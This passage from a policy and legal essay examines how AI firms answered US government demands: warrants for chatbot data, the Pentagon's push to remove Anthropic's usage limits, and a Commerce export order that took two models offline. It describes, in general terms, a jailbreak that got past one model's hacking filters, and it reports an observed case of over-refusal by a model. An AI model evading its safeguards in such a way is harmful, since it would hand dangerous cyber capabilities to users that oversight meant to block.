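The production rates don't show that Microsoft resists more than Apple. Apple challenged 3,043 of its US requests, at least in part. Only 1,533 requests ended with no data, so Apple must have challenged at least 1,510 requests and then produced some data anyway. The production rate counts all of these as compliance, whether Apple gave investigators everything they asked for or only a customer's name.

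A low rate can be just as misleading. Microsoft rejected 20.6% of its consumer requests, but in another 13% it simply found no data.

A strict policy may even raise the share of requests for which a firm produces data. Investigators who know that a firm will reject a subpoena for messages will bring a warrant instead, and the firm will comply. OpenAI requires American police to have a warrant or its equivalent for content, but only a subpoena for non-content data, and it produced data more often for content requests than for non-content requests.

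Firms also refer investigators to their business customers. When police want data about an employee of a company that buys Microsoft's services, Microsoft tells them to ask the employer. It received 190 requests about such customers in the same six months and produced data in 94 cases. Anthropic likewise encourages agencies to go to the customer where possible. For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, this may be a cheaper way to avoid a demand than a lawsuit, although the police may still get the data from the customer.

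AI developers receive far fewer requests than the older platforms, but the number is rising quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025, and 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported none for the first half of 2025. With so few requests, its production rates could change a great deal from one period to the next.

### Demands for chatbot conversations

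The first publicly known US warrant for ChatGPT user data came to light in October 2025 after a court in Maine unsealed it. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported that agents from Homeland Security Investigations were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse site. This seems to be the case Abdalla described, in which the user had shared prompts with an undercover officer, though Abdalla said the officer worked for the FBI. The warrant asked OpenAI for the user's name, address, payment details and other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied and sent a spreadsheet.

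OpenAI had little reason to fight the warrant. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2025) considered it properly limited, because it sought whoever had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive answers. The worry was about later warrants, because if OpenAI can find the account behind one prompt, it can presumably list everyone who has asked about, say, an abortion clinic or a protest.

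Police have made "reverse" demands of this kind to Google for years, asking who searched for an address or whose phone was near a crime scene. After Google began complying with location warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) urged AI companies to refuse overbroad demands from the start, and expected years of litigation over them. OpenAI has an argument for refusing because its policy requires a request to identify the accounts "unambiguously".

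It also matters whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because the Act requires a warrant for the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn argued that typing to a machine can count as communication, since courts have for over twenty years treated what people send to websites as electronic communications, even with only a computer at the other end. The agent who sought the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn conceded that the citation may have been copied from a template. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But xAI's policy would permit "a subpoena, court order, or warrant", so it is less clear what xAI would insist on.

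OpenAI fought much harder against a private opponent. *The New York Times* had sued it in 2023 for training on the paper's articles without permission, and other newspapers brought similar suits. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but it had to comply until 26 September, when an agreement between the parties, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), ended its duty to keep new conversations. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

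The newspapers also asked to read some of the conversations, at first 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only what was relevant. In November Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI argued its case publicly in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) and asked the judge to reconsider. She refused in December, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review reported that Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from people who had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

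By resisting, OpenAI got a few months' delay and a sample one-sixth the size the newspapers wanted. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

A government demand would follow somewhat different rules. The newspapers were looking for patterns in millions of conversations and could use anonymous ones, whereas police usually want to know who wrote what. Police also need probable cause for a warrant, a standard the newspapers did not have to meet. But the case shows that a court can make a developer keep conversations it had promised to delete, and that users' privacy alone may not persuade a judge to withhold them. While OpenAI was keeping those conversations for the newspapers, they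 were also available to any investigator with a warrant.

### How well these suits check the government

Rozenshtein's view that firms act as a check on surveillance depends on some firm being able to sue. Users seldom can, because they often do not know about the demand, may lack legal standing to challenge it and rarely have the money. Yahoo and Microsoft could afford years of litigation, and OpenAI and Anthropic now can too. A small AI company with a few engineers would be in much the same position as Lavabit.

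A firm also needs a reason to pay for a court fight. Apple markets its products as private and Microsoft sells regional data storage, so each fought over something it could advertise. Pfefferkorn thought AI users might also reward resistance, and pointed to the surge in downloads of Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Firms can have reasons not to fight as well, and Pfefferkorn asked whether Altman's closeness to the Trump administration would affect how OpenAI answers federal demands.

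In 2008, a general counsel comparing AT&T with Yahoo would have concluded that helping the government was safer than resisting it. AT&T had helped the NSA copy internet traffic for years without a clear legal basis, and that year Congress protected companies from lawsuits over such help in the law that replaced the Protect America Act. That spring, the government had asked for ruinous fines against Yahoo for refusing to cooperate until a court had ruled.

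Much of what the government collects in secret also falls outside these suits. In the second half of 2025, Apple received between 500 and 999 FISA orders for content, covering at least 77,500 accounts, while the 16,809 ordinary US requests covered 52,948. Apple is allowed to report the secret orders only in broad ranges, and it doesn't publish how many it contested. Some of these orders may have led to a court fight like Yahoo's, but the public would probably not hear of it for years.

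Firms have had some success against secrecy in ordinary criminal cases. Over eighteen months, Microsoft received 1,752 gag orders with no end date, and in 2016 it sued. The Justice Department responded in October 2017 with guidelines that limited most such orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the suit. But prosecutors could ask for renewals, and four years later Microsoft's president was calling for an end to such secret orders, as Axios' *The feds' dangerous data-grab game* reported.

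He was responding to news of leak investigations during Trump's first term. In February 2018 Apple had received a subpoena for records on 73 phone numbers and 36 email addresses, some of which belonged to Democratic members of the House Intelligence Committee, their staff and relatives. The subpoena did not describe the investigation, and a gag order kept Apple from telling anyone until 2021. Apple gave prosecutors basic account records and later said it could not have worked out what they were looking for without searching its customers' accounts. If Apple had known that the Justice Department was investigating members of Congress, it might well have gone to court.

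## When the home government wants safeguards removed: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the data cases, the government wanted something a firm had stored. In early 2026 the Pentagon made a change demand, telling Anthropic to give up two contractual limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon as a customer. It then challenged the government's response in two courts, which disagreed.

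### From the contract to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

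According to the facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not technically enforce these written limits, read the military's prompts or directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. From December, Dario Amodei traded emails and draft wording with the Pentagon's Emil Michael. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

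Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

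Shortly before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. On 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The next day, as the designation letters reached Anthropic, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

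### What each side was worried about

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he worried more about the law. Like Rozenshtein, he thought it had not kept up with AI, so a promise to keep to lawful uses would permit surveillance Congress had never considered. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

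The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who supported the government in court, made this argument in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it could not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

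Officials also feared that Claude might fail them during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid on Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic did not object to that use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

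The worry about reliability is reasonable, since no commander wants to have to call a supplier during a battle. But removing two prohibitions from a contract would not have prevented problems like the health agency's, which came from the model's own refusals. The government's lawyers later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract said. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, pointed out that by this reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by signing.

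### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress had most recently extended it to September 2026. The Biden administration had used its information-gathering provisions to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening the much stronger powers in Title I of the Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explained what they allow:

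- **Priority orders.** The president can put the government's order ahead of a company's other customers. If Anthropic were short of computing power, it would have to serve the Pentagon first. Officials use this power regularly.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a company to accept and carry out a contract that it would rather turn down, if he finds it capable of doing the work.
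- **Allocation.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

A priority order would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and was asking for different terms. It would have needed to compel a contract or allocate the service, and courts have rarely had to decide how far those powers extend.

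Much would have depended on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. Regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replied that if Congress had meant this, it should have said so clearly.

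If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the two prohibitions, it would have argued that this was the same product on new terms, and that the president may allocate a service on whatever conditions he chooses. Anthropic would have answered that its limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power favoured the government.

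An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain requests would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But judges have grown sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording, and in early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on such grounds. The government would still have had a stronger legal case than the FBI had against Apple, because the Act expressly allows it to compel production.

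Retraining would also have raised Apple's compelled-speech objection. If a developer's choices in training a model are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, then an order to remove the model's refusals forces the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that the Constitution protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument seems weaker against a demand about contract terms, since deleting a clause does not change what the model says.

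Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. A later court victory could have restored lost contract terms, but retraining would have been harder to undo because the new model would already exist and the government might have a copy.

A threat like this can work even if the government never carries it out. The company's lawyers cannot predict how a judge would rule, its executives face possible criminal penalties, and officials lose little by raising the subject. Baker observed that simply having such a power available is sometimes enough to get a company to agree. But Anthropic refused two days after hearing the threat, and by the end of the week the government had apparently dropped the idea, possibly because officials doubted that they would win in court.

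Lin and Rozenshtein both found it hard to reconcile the government's claim that Anthropic was essential to national defence with its claim a few days later that the company was a danger to national security. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can badly need a supplier it distrusts. The government's behaviour is harder to explain, since *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

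### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under one of the laws.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other things |
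| Court | District court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Neither law had an established body of case law. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

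Lin's interim ruling in March suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. So the Pentagon's contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, while civilian agencies could buy it.

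By August the government had given up much of its technical case. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first. The government did not rebut this, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still said it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the memo called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

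Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the sanctions. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

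A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but this did not help its case. Katsas wrote that the military could not use models that stayed "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version in training. He also held that any failure to warn the company beforehand was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its objections and Hegseth had rejected them in June.

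Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought Congress meant deliberate, deceptive interference. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes did not fit that description.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks, which included the phrases "Leftwing nut jobs" and "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

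But the two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from many of the same events. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The timing of the ultimatum supports this, because Hegseth threatened the label two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years and that nobody called them a security risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo gives some support to both judges, because he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company took its case to the public.

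On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

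If the ruling stands, it could apply well beyond contract terms. A model's trained refusals also deny the user a function, so the majority's reading seems to let the Pentagon treat any such safeguard it dislikes as a supply chain risk. Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### What Anthropic had to bargain with

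The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. If officials had responded to Anthropic's refusal by letting the agreement lapse, the company would have lost that revenue and perhaps some work through defence contractors. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions, if they took full effect, would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power and are also major Pentagon contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have lost the computers it runs on.

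Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, which is probably why officials targeted those customers too. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company with worries about the sanctions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The directives raised S, the size of the sanction in the earlier discussion of firms that consider leaving a country, and Lin's ruling lowered it again. Lin could not restore the government's business, but her ruling made losing it much less damaging to Anthropic. A firm can refuse demands more often if it expects a ruling like hers than if it expects one like the D.C. Circuit's.

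It is unclear how much Anthropic has lost. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's statement that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and had hurt its reputation before a planned public share offering. Anthropic had an obvious reason to give a high estimate. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave those reports little weight because she had blocked most of the sanctions by then.

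The military's reliance on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage, but not enough to stop the Pentagon from ordering Claude's removal from all its systems within 180 days. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that the military uses Claude mainly through a Palantir system called Maven, and that Claude helped it strike over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. This dependence probably explains the six-month transition and may explain why Michael was still negotiating on 4 March. Nobody seems to have published what the change cost the Pentagon, but trade associations told Lin's court that contractors were having to rebuild products and that the sanctions had left "workflows thrown into disarray".

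Anthropic's next model, Mythos, may have helped it more. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. News reports around that time said NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk six weeks earlier. This fits the idea that a developer's leverage comes largely from the model a government does not have yet, although the terms on which the agencies got Mythos are not public.

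Anthropic also had a good deal of institutional support. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations. Thayer filed the only brief listed for the government. These briefs do not measure public opinion, and they did not persuade the court's majority.

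### Rivals that accepted the terms

Anthropic's position was weak before Hegseth issued his ultimatum, because its competitors had already agreed to supply the military. By February, xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading developers had accepted them for unclassified work. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". On 28 February, the day after the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems.

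OpenAI said this agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and had more guardrails than Anthropic's. But Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use", with limits tied to laws and policies that the government can change. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater".

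If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for something it accepted from OpenAI, and OpenAI may even have got better terms because the Pentagon suddenly needed a replacement. If the limits are weak, the military ended up with a supplier that restricts it less than Anthropic did. In that case, Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it objected to but did not make those uses less likely.

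If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to soften its terms, do without the best models or try using the Defense Production Act. But each company had a reason to accept the terms, because it would get the business that the others gave up. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic while OpenAI was taking over Anthropic's work. The sanctions then gave companies another reason to accept. EFF, which also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the sanctions were a message to other firms to follow the government's wishes or expect similar treatment.

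The dispute counts against Bremmer's view that being indispensable protects a firm, because officials accepted considerable disruption to remove Anthropic. It supports Goldsmith and Wu only in part. The Pentagon never got Claude without the two limits, but it did not need to, because other companies would sell it something similar. A government with several suppliers can exclude the one that refuses without testing whether it can legally compel that firm. It would have much more reason to try compulsion if one developer were far ahead of the others, and no court has yet ruled on whether the Defense Production Act would allow it.

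## When the home government wants a model withdrawn or tested first

The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of Claude, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department wanted the company to stop offering two models because officials thought the safeguards on one were too weak. This time Anthropic obeyed within five hours and did not sue.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic considers it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems, could use it. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters meant to block dangerous hacking work.

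Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about fifty more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

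On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

At 1 p.m. the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

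Some later accounts say the 90-minute deadline came with the letter, but according to the company source, it came with the phone call. Anthropic did not do what officials asked by phone, even with a deadline, but it complied once it had a legal order backed by criminal penalties.

The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens. Each failure to block a foreign national might have been a violation, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

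Lutnick seems to have wanted the models offline. When Amodei rang him that night, having realised that they would have to be taken down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Export law does not let the Commerce Secretary simply forbid Americans to use an American product at home, but the licence requirement had that effect.

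### Two accounts of the jailbreak and the refusal

David Sacks, co-lead of Trump's council of technology advisers, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites officials who said they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything".

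People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to resolve the issue. They say officials had raised no national security threat before that Friday, although the company had told the government about the planned release several times. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the models when officials first asked. It is unclear whether it also refused to fix the jailbreak, and nobody has published a record of the calls. Amodei argued on the phone that the jailbreak was narrow, which an alarmed official could easily have heard as a refusal. Officials took more than two weeks to accept a fix, so one was hardly possible within 90 minutes, and the demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models was in practice a demand to withdraw them.

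The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit.

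Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This created a safety margin, so someone who got slightly past the filters would still not reach Fable's dangerous abilities. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers had got only as far as this margin.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). But a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate.

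The public evidence favours Anthropic, but it is one-sided because the government has published none of its tests. Officials could also reasonably have worried more about what a more persistent attacker might get from the model than about the flaws Amazon found. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address that worry. A better answer is that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

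The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. A better filter on Fable would do little about a Glasswing partner with ties to China, so another developer trying to avoid such an order could not be sure what to fix.

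### The terms of the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and security experts know of no way to build them. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved as the talks grew more technical, going through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists.

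On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick could choose who used Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, which may explain why the model with fewer safeguards came back first. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

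Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in his letter. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.)

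Anthropic went further in its own announcement. It said that when a new model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set up teams for joint research.

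Anthropic got better terms than officials first wanted, because the officials settled for a filter that almost always stopped one technique. But Anthropic lost eighteen days of sales, and its promises about future models may well remain in effect after the dispute ends.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers,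 but had never used one this broadly.

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows the design of a controlled machine to an Indian engineer who works in California on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge there. This is called a "deemed export", and it occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreigner.

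Officials could apply these rules to an AI model in three ways:

| What they would control | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with, for example, a cyberattack | Lutnick's letter named whole models and no particular answers |
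| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that using cloud software is not an export |

Export-control law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. A foreign customer of Fable receives only the model's answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release.

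In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the Commerce Department did not already have this power. The bill is good evidence of this, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. However, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

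Rozenshtein suggested another argument for the government. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include software for cyberattacks. If Fable gives a foreign user such information, the answer may be an export. This could justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them. The dispute over the jailbreak would therefore matter here too.

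The security argument for controlling remote use is stronger than the legal one. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that remote access lets people abroad use a model's abilities while the technology stays in the United States. A foreign intelligence agency that wanted to break into one network might need Mythos for only an afternoon. If that is the danger, controlling only the weights would miss most of it, but Congress would probably have to extend the law to cover remote use.

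Lutnick's legal grounds caused further problems. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in a small group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to Canadians and Britons too. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed that power's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

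Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters. His explanation addresses the type of letter but not the emerging-technology power, which the members had also asked about.

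No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Voluntary testing before release

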